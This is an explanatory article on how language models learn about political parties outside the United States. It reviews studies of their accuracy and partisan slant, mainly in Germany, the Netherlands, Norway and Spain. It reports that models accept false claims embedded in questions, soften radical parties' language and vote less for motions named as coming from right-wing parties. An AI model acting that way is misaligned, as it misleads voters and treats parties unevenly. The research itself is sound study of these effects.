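# Political bias and uneven party knowledge in language models outside the United States

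## How a language model comes to know political parties

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them political questions, such as what a party would do about rents, how it voted on asylum, or which party is closest to their own views. The answers can go wrong in two ways. The model may report one party's positions accurately and another's badly, or it may favour one party by agreeing with it more often, praising it or steering voters towards it.

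Most research on these problems has used English prompts and American politics, with its two parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, found only a few studies of other countries, typically with small sets of questions. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, make a similar complaint about tests of language models in general, and add that translating a test does not change the country it is about. A parliament elsewhere may have nine or fifteen parties, including some that newspapers have covered for a century and some founded after the model was built.

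### Pretraining, alignment tuning and web search

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and news. Software has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, those numbers hold a lot of information about the world, though nobody entered any of it directly.

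A model therefore learns about a party only to the extent that people have written about it. If thousands of pages discuss the VVD, the Dutch conservative-liberal party, and its views on tax, the model has learned from many examples how text about the VVD and tax usually continues. For a party with a few dozen pages, it produces whatever usually follows the name of a similar party, which may be wrong. The source of the pages also matters, since a model can learn about one party mostly from its own programme and about another mostly from its opponents. The collection also has an end date. GroenLinks and the Dutch Labour Party (PvdA), which had already run on a joint list, merged on 1 July 2026 into a party called PRO. A model whose collection ends well before then has plenty of text about the two older parties and very little about the new one.

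Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then use alignment tuning to turn it into the tuned model that the public uses. They first train it on instructions paired with example answers. Then they collect preference ratings, in which people (or another model) pick the better of two answers to the same question, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked.

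This second stage usually uses far less text than pretraining and adds few facts about parties. It mainly affects whether the model answers political questions, how many caveats it adds, and whether it names a party when a voter asks for one. These habits can differ between parties. For example, a model tuned to be careful with anything that looks extremist may give a short, guarded answer about a radical party even if it could have summarised the party's programme correctly.

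Many chatbots can also search the web when a user asks a question, which engineers call retrieval. The system writes a search query, fetches some pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model's internal numbers don't change, but its answer can now draw on text published that morning. A search for PRO would turn up its leader and programme, provided the system runs a search and picks current pages. What the user learns about a party then depends partly on which sites rank highly, and a small party with little on its website can be poorly covered here too.

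### Fifteen parties instead of two

The Dutch party system, for example, is very different from the American one. In the October 2025 election, 27 parties and lists stood for the 150 seats in the lower house, and 15 won at least one. About 0.67% of the vote is enough for a seat. The two largest parties, the social-liberal D66 and the radical-right PVV, won 26 seats each.

Political scientists measure this kind of fragmentation with the effective number of parties, which gives large parties more weight than small ones. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the parties' squared seat shares, so two equal parties give 2. The Dutch figure rose from 3.8 in 1989 to 8.5 in 2021, according to *The Ever-Changing and Ever-Stable Dutch Party System* (Otjes and de Lange, 2024). The seats won in 2025 give 8.2. Testing a model on every pair of parties takes one comparison when there are two parties and 105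 when there are fifteen.

Dutch parties also gain and lose support quickly. New Social Contract (NSC), founded in 2023, won 20 seats that year, joined the government, and lost every seat in 2025. D66 went from 9 seats to 26 over the same period. According to the Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek's *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026), a summary of the national election study, the 2025 election was among the most volatile since the Second World War. Training text from 2023 and 2024 would include a great deal about NSC, which has since almost disappeared.

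No Dutch party comes near a majority, so parties govern in coalitions, and a party's record in government is usually a record of compromises. The current cabinet of D66, the VVD and the Christian-democratic CDA holds only 66 seats and needs opposition votes to pass laws. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on* that in November 2026 D66 and the CDA struck a tax deal with two opposition parties, and the VVD voted against its own cabinet's tax plan. It is usually safe to guess that the president's party in Washington backs the president's bill, but a similar guess about the VVD would have been wrong. Government and opposition are not two stable camps either. Otjes and de Lange note that since 1918 at least one governing party has always stayed on when the cabinet changed.

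Some countries also have regional parties. Spain has ERC and Junts, both Catalan nationalist, and much of the writing about them is in Catalan, which has far less text online than Spanish or English. The Netherlands has few regional parties, since the whole country votes as one constituency.

In the United States, a party's position on taxes is a fair guide to its position on abortion or immigration, but European political scientists generally place parties on two axes. The economic axis runs from redistribution and public spending on the left to free markets on the right. The cultural axis, often called GAL-TAN, runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist". The table places six Dutch parties on both axes, following Otjes and de Lange.

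| Party | Seats won in 2025 | Economic policy | Cultural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks-PvdA, now PRO (greens and social democrats) | 20 | left | progressive |
| D66 (social liberals) | 26 | centre | progressive |
| VVD (conservative liberals) | 22 | right | liberal on ethical questions, increasingly strict on immigration |
| PVV (populist radical right) | 26 | mixes left and right | strongly against immigration |
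| ChristenUnie (Christian social) | 3 | centre-left | against abortion and euthanasia, centre-left on immigration |
| SGP (orthodox Protestant) | 3 | right | against abortion and euthanasia, strict on immigration |

A model that labelled the ChristenUnie "left" would get the party's view of abortion wrong, and one that labelled it "Christian conservative" would get its view of immigration wrong. Placing the party on two axes would still lose some of this difference, since both issues belong to the cultural axis. The PVV is hard to label for a different reason. It wants to close the borders to asylum seekers, as does the hardline right-wing party JA21. But when JA21 compared its answers with those of other parties in 2025, its leader said that it agreed with the VVD on more than 90% of issues and less often with the PVV. He explained that the PVV had moved to the left on economics (DutchNews.nl,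 *Stemwijzer launched to guide voters through electoral jungle*, 2025).

This pattern extends beyond the Netherlands. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, found that a party's economic position had effectively no correlation with its position on European integration, while positions on immigration and European integration correlated at 0.53. They also found that radical-right parties varied widely on economics. So in Europe, "the model leans left" is an incomplete finding unless it specifies the axis.

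### Four records of where parties stand

Researchers need a reference for parties' positions to check whether a model describes a party correctly, or to work out which parties its own answers resemble. They mostly use four kinds, each with its own weaknesses.

**Voting advice applications** ask users to agree or disagree with policy statements and rank the parties by how closely their answers match. The Dutch StemWijzer started on paper in 1985 and became the model for the German Wahl-O-Mat. As Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf describes the German procedure, a group of young people drafts about 100 statements from the party programmes, the parties take positions that their own leadership authorises, and the organisers keep 38 statements on which the parties clearly differ. Count "agree" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "disagree" as −1. The distance between a user and a party is then the sum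 of the differences across all statements, with double weight for any that the user marks as important, and the party with the smallest distance comes first. These tools reach a large public. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, which runs the Wahl-O-Mat, counted 26 million uses before the 2025 federal election in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). Most such tools use what parties plan to do, though a few look back at how they voted, as Louwerse and van Well (2023) point out in *Hoe representatief is de stemhulp die terugkijkt?*

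In **expert surveys**, political scientists judge where each party falls on numbered scales. The main one is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which has run since 1999. In 2024, 609 specialists placed 279 parties in 31 countries. The survey's economic and GAL-TAN scales are the usual way to map a party system, but a party's position on the map does not show how it would answer a particular question about rent control.

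Coders for the Manifesto Project divide election programmes into short statements and assign each statement to a category, using the same scheme for all countries. The dataset records the share of each programme that falls into each category, which measures emphasis more than agreement or disagreement. According to Princeton University's *Manifesto Project Database*, it covers more than 50 countries and goes back to 1945. A companion collection, which Merz describes, holds the text of many of the programmes with the codes attached.

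**Parliamentary votes** record what parties did. A typical vote is on a motion, a proposal by a member of parliament that asks the government to act or states a view. The Dutch lower house normally records votes on motions by party. On 18 June 2024, twelve parties, from the Socialist Party to the far-right Forum for Democracy, supported one motion, but it failed because the three parties that opposed it (PVV, VVD and NSC) held 81 of the 150 seats (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 such motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 votes from Spain, coding a vote in favour as 1 and a vote against as −1. To account for changes in the Dutch parties, they entered 0 for the combined GroenLinks-PvdA where the two had voted differently before joining forces, and credited NSC with votes that its leader, Pieter Omtzigt, had cast before the party existed.

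### Knowledge and slant

Parties' recorded answers to a voting advice questionnaire can be used to test a language model for both party knowledge and slant. Party knowledge is how accurately a model reports a party's documented positions, votes or people, and a difference in that accuracy between parties is a knowledge asymmetry. Asking a model how the VVD answered a StemWijzer statement tests party knowledge, because the reply is right or wrong. Slant is a systematic tendency to agree with, praise, recommend or better serve some parties. There is no correct reply when a model is asked whether it agrees with the statement itself, but if its replies over many statements are closer to some parties' answers than to others', that is one sign of slant. Dalerci and colleagues explicitly distinguish knowledge from slant. To test knowledge, they give a model a Wahl-O-Mat statement, a party and an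 election year, ask how the party answered, and mark the reply against the official record.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction between uneven knowledge and bias matters. Two models identify the positions of parties A and B on ten yes-or-no questions, then recommend a party to a voter. The first model gets A's position right on 9 questions but B's on only 5. It favours neither party and recommends whichever appears to match the voter on more questions. The second model gets each party's position right on 9 questions but always recommends A.

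The right advice for a voter who agrees with A on 6 questions and with B on 8 is B. The second model recommends A, as it does to everybody. The first model will tend to recommend A as well. Its single error about A lowers the apparent match only slightly, from 6 to an average of 5.8. But it gets five of B's ten yes-or-no answers wrong, which is no better than guessing, so the apparent match with B drops from 8 to about 5. A researcher who looked only at the recommendations would see A from both models and might well call both biased towards A.

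The first model's ignorance does not always hurt B. The model would tend to recommend B to a voter who agrees with A on 4 questions and with B on 2, because it estimates B's match at about 5 whatever the voter thinks. A quiz on party positions would reveal this model's lack of knowledge. Giving both models the correct positions would identify the second model, because it would keep recommending A while the first switched to B.

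A model can get about half the answers right without knowing anything about the parties. In the German data of Dalerci and colleagues, which cover 4,788 positions of 64 parties, the parties agreed with 47.5% of the statements, so a model that always answered "agree" would score 47.5%. Researchers call this a constant-answer baseline, and a model has to beat it before its score counts as evidence of knowledge.

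One explanation for why language models treat parties unevenly is that the text used in pretraining covers some parties more fully, or more favorably, than others. The other is that alignment tuning, through the example answers and preference ratings that developers use, leads models to respond differently to different parties.

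## What models know and get wrong about parties outside the United States

In a large German test, the best language models reported a party's position correctly about two times out of three. Dalerci and colleagues tested 39 models from 13 developers on 4,788 party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat for the four federal elections from 2013 to 2025. They prompted each model in German, once per position, to answer agree, disagree or neutral. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini tied for first place with 67.1%, and the tenth-best model scored 60.1%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 47.5%, so the top ten models' answers clearly reflect some knowledge of German parties.

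Weaker models did far worse. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same benchmark, reports a median score of 31.2% for small European models and about 58.7% for medium-sized and large European ones. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the small models' result. They may often have answered "neutral", which was the party's real answer in only 12.8% of cases. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o Mini, which Dalerci and colleagues class as small, beat the larger GPT-4o, which scored 62.4%. European models had no advantage on German politics, and the best of them, Mistral Small 3.1, came fifth.

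A model can also get a party's position right when that position wasn't in its training text. GPT-4o Mini's training text ends in October 2023, so it could not have included any party's answers for the 2025 election. The model could still guess many of them from a party's earlier positions or the kind of party it is. A green party, for example, will probably want a speed limit on the motorway. The 67.1% therefore measures both memory and sensible guessing.

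Neither paper gives accuracy by party, and the average is a poor measure of accuracy on the parties that most Germans vote for. Even if seven well-known parties had answered 38 statements in all four elections, they would account for only 1,064 of the 4,788 positions. The rest come from small parties, most of which have never held a seat in the Bundestag.

More recent models have done better on well-known parties. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash in May and June 2026 on the answers that seven German and eight Dutch parties gave to the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer in 2025. Most of their prompts included a passage explaining the party's position. In one condition they removed it, so a model could either admit that it lacked evidence or answer from memory. GPT-5.4 always declined in the German test. Claude and Qwen usually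 noted the missing evidence but often answered anyway. When they did, 93% of Claude's answers and 79% of Qwen's matched the German party's real position.

Models have probably learned something about German parties in the past year or two, since the ten best models in the MÖVE test all came out in 2025 or earlier. But the difference between 93% and 67.1% may overstate how much they learned, because Claude and Qwen chose which questions to answer, the parties were all prominent, and Peters and colleagues think the models' training text probably runs close to the elections. Nobody has tested the newer models on all 4,788 positions in these two studies, so it is unclear how they would do on the small parties.

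### Questions that contain a mistake

A model that can state a party's position may still go along with a user whose question misstates it. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, using the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election and four German parties: the Left, the social-democratic SPD, the conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD.

The models first answered direct questions about each position, in a true and a false version. For example, one question asked whether the AfD favoured permanent border controls inside the EU, and another asked whether it did not. A model that always said yes would score 50%. GPT-4o got 76.5% right, Mistral-7B 61.6% and Llama-3-8B 51.4%. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of the true versions but only 63.6% of the false ones, and the gap for Mistral was even wider (80.1% and 43.1%). Both models tended strongly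 to agree with the question, so testing only true claims would have overstated how well GPT-4o knew these parties.

Lachenmaier and colleagues then asked questions that assumed a false claim, such as whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%, and the rest were too vague to classify. It rejected false claims more often when it had answered direct questions about the position correctly. But even when all six direct answers were correct (three attempts at each of two versions), it rejected the false claim in all three attempts only 52.7% of the time. Mistral accepted false claims in 64.1% of its answers.

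These are old models, and the two smaller ones were weak even in 2024. All three came out shortly before the election, so their training text may not have included the parties' answers, which could explain some of the wrong direct answers. A model without that information should still not accept a false claim about a party's position, because it can respond that it lacks the information.

### Ordering parties and placing them

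The Wahl-O-Mat records whether a party agrees with a statement. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested whether models know how much attention a party gives to an issue. They used the Manifesto Project's figures for four parties in Japan in 2021 and four in South Korea in 2020, on ten issues including environmental protection, the military and welfare. They sorted the figures into four levels by the share of a party's programme that an issue took up: "not a stated priority" (less than 1%), minor emphasis (1% to 5%), moderate emphasis (5% to 10%) and core priority (more than 10%).

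Seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered two kinds of questions in English. In the comparison task, the model had to pick which of a country's four parties emphasized an issue most and which emphasized it least. In the placement task, it had to give a single party's level of emphasis on an issue.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
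| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at exactly the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

Models scored about 58% on two of these tasks, but only the first score is evidence of knowledge. They named the top party out of four 58.1% of the time, whereas always naming the same party would have been right only 22.2% of the time. On the second task, they came within one level of the correct answer on a four-level scale 58.8% of the time. That is much worse than always answering "minor emphasis", which would have passed 80.7% of the time because the true level was usually one of the bottom three.

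Models tended to overstate how much parties emphasized an issue. They described it as a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, while the Manifesto Project's figures put it that high in only 33.7%. A model can make this error and still rank the parties correctly. Suppose that two parties barely mention the environment, a third gives it a minor emphasis and a fourth a moderate one. A model that places every party one level too high will get all four placements wrong but still identify the greenest party. To check whether the models' placements preserved the correct order, Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by each model's own placements. Where a single party came out on top, it was the correct one 52.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 60.0% that models achieved on the same cases when asked to compare parties directly.

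Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order because people write about parties by comparing them. Journalists often say that one party cares more about welfare than another, but hardly ever say what percentage of a manifesto deals with welfare. To check that the four levels were usable, Attia and Chudziak reran the test with the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, and placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%.

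This result rules out a broken scale or a faulty scoring program. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, since a model given the answer only needs to copy it. The models may also have understood the labels differently. A party can reasonably call the environment a core priority while devoting 6% of its programme to it, which the scale counts as moderate emphasis. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that a model might hold a correct belief but fail to express it on their scale, and propose testing a finer one.

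The prompt told models to say so if they were not confident, and they varied widely in how often they did. Claude Sonnet declined 54.2% of the placement questions and Gemini declined none, while the other five models ranged from 1.4% to 15.3%. Declining counted as a failure to place the party, so Claude's score of 20.8% was one of the lowest. Yet it got 15 of the 33 placements it attempted right, or about 45%. DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest score at 26.4%, was right on about 28% of its attempts. Claude may have attempted easier questions, but a voter would still be better off with a model that declines when it is not confident.

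Attia and Chudziak left one of the ten issues, "Economic Goals", out of their main results because its name is misleading. Manifesto Project coders use this category only for general economic statements that fit nowhere else, although it sounds like a measure of how much a party cares about the economy. A party with detailed plans for markets, technology and business incentives therefore scores low on it, because coders put those plans in other categories. The models confidently called "Economic Goals" a core priority for these parties, and marking those answers wrong would have tested whether the models knew the coding manual.

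They also found that the way software reads an answer can change the result substantially. They compared the party each model named as having the most emphasis with the party that ranked highest in the model's own placements. The two agreed 86.2% of the time when the model ended its answer with a labelled line, but appeared to agree only 58.0% of the time when the software had to find the party's name in ordinary prose. In about a quarter of those prose answers, the software picked the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis, which is impossible.

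### A wider range of countries

Germany, Japan and South Korea are rich democracies with plenty of text online. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 countries, including Egypt, India, Indonesia and five in Latin America. One group of experts wrote short reference texts on 30 sensitive topics, such as elections in Egypt, caste in India and corruption in Colombia. A separate group scored what eight free chatbots wrote about the same topics in 2025, in English and local languages. The scores ran from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

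The chatbots did reasonably well everywhere. The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt had overall averages above 4.1, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Dragomir and colleagues link the differences to how much English-language coverage and official documentation a country has. That explanation fits the United Kingdom, but Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores for factual accuracy (4.38). The choice of topics probably explains part of this. One of Egypt's two topics was LGBTQ+ rights, which human-rights organisations and the international press have documented for decades. Since each country had its own topics, the scores are an imperfect measure of how the chatbots' knowledge varies by country.

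Dragomir and colleagues did not score answers by party, but they noted that the chatbots explained institutions well and were vaguer about who had done what. A voter could therefore learn how the system works without learning what a particular party did. On Egypt, several chatbots described tightly controlled elections, but they varied in how clearly they explained that the authorities disqualify or imprison challengers. On the demolition campaigns that Indians call "bulldozer justice", some were much less explicit than others about the parties and chief ministers involved. On political extremism in France, several focused more on the far right than on the far left.

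### Small and new parties

Models probably know less about small parties than large ones, given how they learn. In a pilot, Attia and Chudziak found that models' knowledge of minor parties was thin and unreliable whichever way they asked. They therefore chose the four largest and best-known parties in each country, so that ignorance of small parties would not distort the comparison between ordering and placing. That suited their purpose, but their main results cannot show how much worse models do on small parties, and they give no figures from the pilot. Dalerci and colleagues have the data to measure this gap for Germany, since their 64 parties range from the CDU/CSU to parties that most Germans would struggle to name.

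Peters and colleagues included two new parties in their study. BSW split from Germany's Left and became a party in 2024, and BBB is a Dutch farmers' party founded in 2019. In one test, they gave models a passage with the party's real position and a contradictory one taken from a similar party. A good answer would point out the contradiction, but for BSW and BBB, models typically merged the two into a single position.

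Peters and colleagues think that a model without firm expectations about a party may fail to detect errors in a passage about it. Most models would presumably detect a problem if a passage said that the Greens wanted to build coal plants, but a model trained on little text about BSW has little to compare a passage about that party with. When given no evidence, Claude and Qwen relied on memory less often for BSW than for other parties, which is consistent with their having learned less about it. Qwen relied on memory much more often for the Left, an older party.

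This explanation is still fairly speculative. Peters and colleagues inferred the strength of a model's expectations from its answers rather than measuring it separately. They could test BSW on only 17 of the 38 German statements, because the party gave no reasons for its other answers. Models also did badly on the CDU/CSU when the passages conflicted, even though no German party has had more coverage over the past 75 years. Peters and colleagues suggest that a contradiction may be harder to spot when a party's positions are less sharply defined, which has little to do with the party's age.

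### Radical parties, left and right

Several studies suggest that models have trouble with radical parties, though not always because they lack knowledge. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) put 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. They mainly measured slant, by asking the models for their own answers and comparing these with the parties' answers. Identical answers scored 1, opposite answers scored 0, and a neutral answer paired with "agree" or "disagree" scored 0.5. All six models agreed least with the AfD, with scores between 36.7% and 44.3%, and most with the Greens or the SPD.

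A role-play in the same study comes closer to testing knowledge. Batzner and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was the leader of a party's parliamentary group and asked it to answer the statements again. A model that knew the party's positions and played along would score close to 100% with that party. Under this scoring rule, answering "neutral" to everything would earn at least 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 67.8% with the CDU/CSU as the conservative leader Friedrich Merz and 70.0% with the Greens as their leader Katharina Dröge, but only 55.9% with the AfD as its leader Alice Weidel. As Weidel, it scored higher with the CDU/CSU (63.8%) and the liberal FDP (63.7%) than with the AfD.

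GPT-3.5 may not have known the AfD's positions, or it may have known them and toned them down. The role-play cannot show which. Without any role, the model agreed with the AfD 43.3% of the time and with the Greens 63.5%. Playing Weidel raised its match with the AfD by almost 13 points, about twice as much as playing Dröge raised its match with the Greens. Much of the AfD's low score therefore comes from GPT-3.5's default answers.

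When Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about party positions, they found no false beliefs about the AfD or the CDU/CSU, but some about the left-leaning parties. They counted a false belief whenever the model answered at most one of the six direct questions about a position correctly. GPT-4o also rejected false claims about the AfD more readily than false claims about other parties, even where its direct answers showed that it was unsure of the facts. This seems to reflect how the model handles the AfD more than what it knows about the party. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show how much the results depend on the question asked.

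Models can also report a radical party's position correctly but make it sound milder. Peters and colleagues found that all three models they tested sometimes softened parties' language, especially that of the AfD and the Left. GPT-5.4 did this the most. When they replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score improved the most. Three smaller language models judged the answers without a human check, and they disagreed more about softening than about any other aspect of impartiality. But the same judges scored the answers with and without party names, so their strictness alone would not explain why removing the names helped.

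A larger test with more parties comes from the European Parliament, though it relies more on reading than on memory. In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin gave five models the topic of a debate and a member's speech, and asked them to predict whether the member voted for or against. The 1,548 test cases were split evenly between the two, so guessing would score about 50%. Predicting each political group's usual vote scored 65.3%, and GPT-4o scored 84.2%. When Yang and colleagues removed the speech and left only the topic and the member's gender, GPT-4o fell to 50.4%. Machine translation had a smaller effect, lowering its accuracy to between 75.8% and 78.1%.

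The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, with and without the member's political group in the prompt.

| Political group | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, group named | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 75.2% | 77.4% | 47.4% | 49.0% |
| Greens/EFA (left) | 66.2% | 67.6% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| S&D (centre-left) | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
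| Renew (liberal centre) | 88.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| EPP (centre-right) | 83.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| ECR (right) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| ID (far right) | 86.1% | 88.6% | 60.0% | 63.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models favour the centre and do worse on both extremes. This fits Llama well, but GPT-4o predicted the far right better than the centre-right. GPT-4o did worst, by a wide margin, on the Greens, who are not an extreme party. The Greens were also the worst-predicted group for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large. Naming the group usually improved predictions for the far right and made little difference for the centre. The largest gain was for Gemini on the ECR, from 76.1% to 86.9%.

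Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches may be more direct and therefore easier to predict. Some of the gaps may also reflect how often each group votes in favour. The test balanced votes for and against overall, but not within each group, and Llama was much better at predicting votes in favour than votes against. A model that leans towards "for" will do well on any group that usually votes in favour, whether or not it interprets the speeches correctly. A baseline that always gives the same answer for a group would show how much of Llama's 88.9% on the centre-left comes from this. In a related error, GPT-4o sometimes mistook criticism for opposition, predicting a vote against when a speaker complained about slow progress but supported the proposal.

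In Switzerland, the weaker results were on the other side. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used GPT-4o Mini to simulate Swiss members of parliament, giving each simulated lawmaker a structured record of the real one's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The simulated lawmakers then rated how well their party's press releases on later referendums represented their views. To check these ratings, Gudiño-Rosero had the model produce a second set based on what the real lawmakers had said in parliament about those referendums.

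If the simulation works, the two sets of ratings should rise and fall together. Their correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens and 0.43 for the liberal FDP, but only 0.25 for the Centre party and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest party on the right. Since the Centre also scored low, the problem is probably not specific to radical parties. Correlations also tend to be low when ratings vary little, so a party whose members nearly all agree with its press releases could score badly even if the simulation were good.

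Gudiño-Rosero offers two explanations for the weaker results on conservative parties. Conservative attitudes may cover a wider range of positions than left-wing ones, which would give the model more mixed evidence about what a lawmaker thinks. Right-wing politicians may also spend more time describing and judging the state of the country, while left-wing politicians say what they want the government to do. A lawmaker's position on a pension bill is easier to infer from a demand for higher pensions than from a complaint about public finances.

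Both explanations concern how politicians speak and what they believe, so they should apply in Brussels as well as Bern. Yet all of the five models Yang and colleagues tested except Llama had more trouble with the Greens than with the right, and GPT-4o's errors about German parties concerned those on the left. The errors do not consistently fall on one side of politics. Gudiño-Rosero also says that differences in how pretraining data represent the parties could have contributed to the Swiss pattern.

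## Which parties models side with, and how far that depends on the test

Models get facts wrong about parties on both sides of politics, but their own political answers mostly lean left. When researchers ask a model whether it agrees with various policies, its answers are usually closest to the positions of left-wing and green parties and furthest from those of the radical right. Batzner and colleagues found this pattern in Germany with six models from 2024 or earlier. Other researchers have since tested models with parliamentary votes, party names and referendums, and the results depend partly on which they use.

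### Voting on real motions

Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using the nearly 16,000 motions and votes they had collected from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They cut each motion down to its operative clauses, which state what the government should do, because the preamble argues for the motion and might sway the models. They told the models to vote for or against and to reply with only that word. Members of the Spanish parliament can abstain, so the models could too in that test. They did not tell the models who had proposed each motion.

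The study tested eight general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini, and six small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. It also tested the Norwegian model NorskGPT for Norway and the Spanish model Águila-7B for Spain. All of these are far less capable than the models people use in late 2026.

Each model ended up with a voting record like a party's. The simplest comparison is the share of motions on which a model and a party voted the same way. Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the same map as the parties, using the economic and GAL-TAN axes of the Chapel Hill survey. No expert has scored models such as GPT-4o Mini on these axes, so they inferred the models' positions from their votes.

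They used partial least squares regression, a statistical method that learns how the parties' votes relate to their expert scores. The method gives every motion a weight on each axis. A motion that divides the economic left from the economic right gets a large weight on the economic axis, and a motion that every party supported gets none. A model's position on an axis is then:

position = average party score + sum over all motions of [weight × (model's vote − average party vote)]

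If mostly right-wing parties supported a tax cut, a vote for it (1) moves the model to the right and a vote against it (−1) moves the model to the left.

Only the parties' votes and scores determine the weights. To check the method, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, calculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing party's scores. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. The method therefore works well for parties, but a model may vote in ways that no party does. A model could be placed in the middle of the map because it votes like a centrist party or because its votes follow no party's pattern, and its position alone would not show which.

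| Country | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Closest parties on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy | D66, GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt on economics; DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA on culture |
| Norway | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party | Labour, Socialist Left, Red Party, Greens |
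| Spain | left-wing parties | the conservative PP and especially the far-right Vox | the Socialists (PSOE), ERC, Junts |

In all three countries, models agreed less with parties further to the right, and this was true of NorskGPT and Águila as well as the general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are centre-left on economics and progressive on culture. The Dutch map only partly supports this. On the GAL-TAN axis, where higher scores are more traditional, the models scored about 5 to 6, while D66, Volt, GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals scored about 1 to 2. The models were near the cultural centre even though they agreed most with left-wing parties on individual motions, perhaps because many of their votes were inconsistent.

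Some of the models were close to guessing. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to "for" and "against", on a scale from 0.5 (a toss-up) to 1 (certainty). The two OpenAI models nearly always scored close to 1. Llama 2 was much less certain, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions. The less certain models were also more scattered on the map.

As in the European Parliament test, a habit of voting "for" could explain some of the agreement with particular parties. Chen and colleagues mention that some models tended strongly towards one answer.

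### The same motion with a different sponsor

A model that supports left-wing motions may simply give left-wing answers to policy questions. It shows a different kind of slant if its vote on the same motion changes with the party that proposed it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues added a party's name to the instruction, asking the model to vote on "the following motion from" the VVD, for example. They repeated every motion with every party in the relevant parliament, which for the Netherlands meant about 40,500 votes per model.

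Chen and colleagues' Entity Bias Index measures how much a model's support for motions changes when the prompt names a party as the sponsor. If a model supports 60 out of 100 motions when the prompt names no sponsor and 52 when it names the PVV, the PVV's index is −8. They also reported increases and decreases separately, because naming a party can add support for some motions and remove it for others.

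Party names lowered models' support for motions more than they raised it, and the decreases followed party lines more closely than the increases. Most models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt named a right-wing party: the VVD, SGP, PVV or Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives or the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP or Vox in Spain. This effect was strong for GPT-4o Mini in all three countries. For GPT-3.5, it was largest with the PVV and Vox.

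The small models were inconsistent. Mistral-7B showed little negative bias in the Netherlands and Spain but was biased against motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek-7B was biased against those from nearly every Spanish party. Llama 2 became more supportive whichever party the prompt named. NorskGPT favoured the Socialist Left but penalised both the Red Party and the Conservatives. A model that reacts the same way to every party is probably reacting to the presence of a name, so the differences between parties are more informative than how far each party's bias score is from zero.

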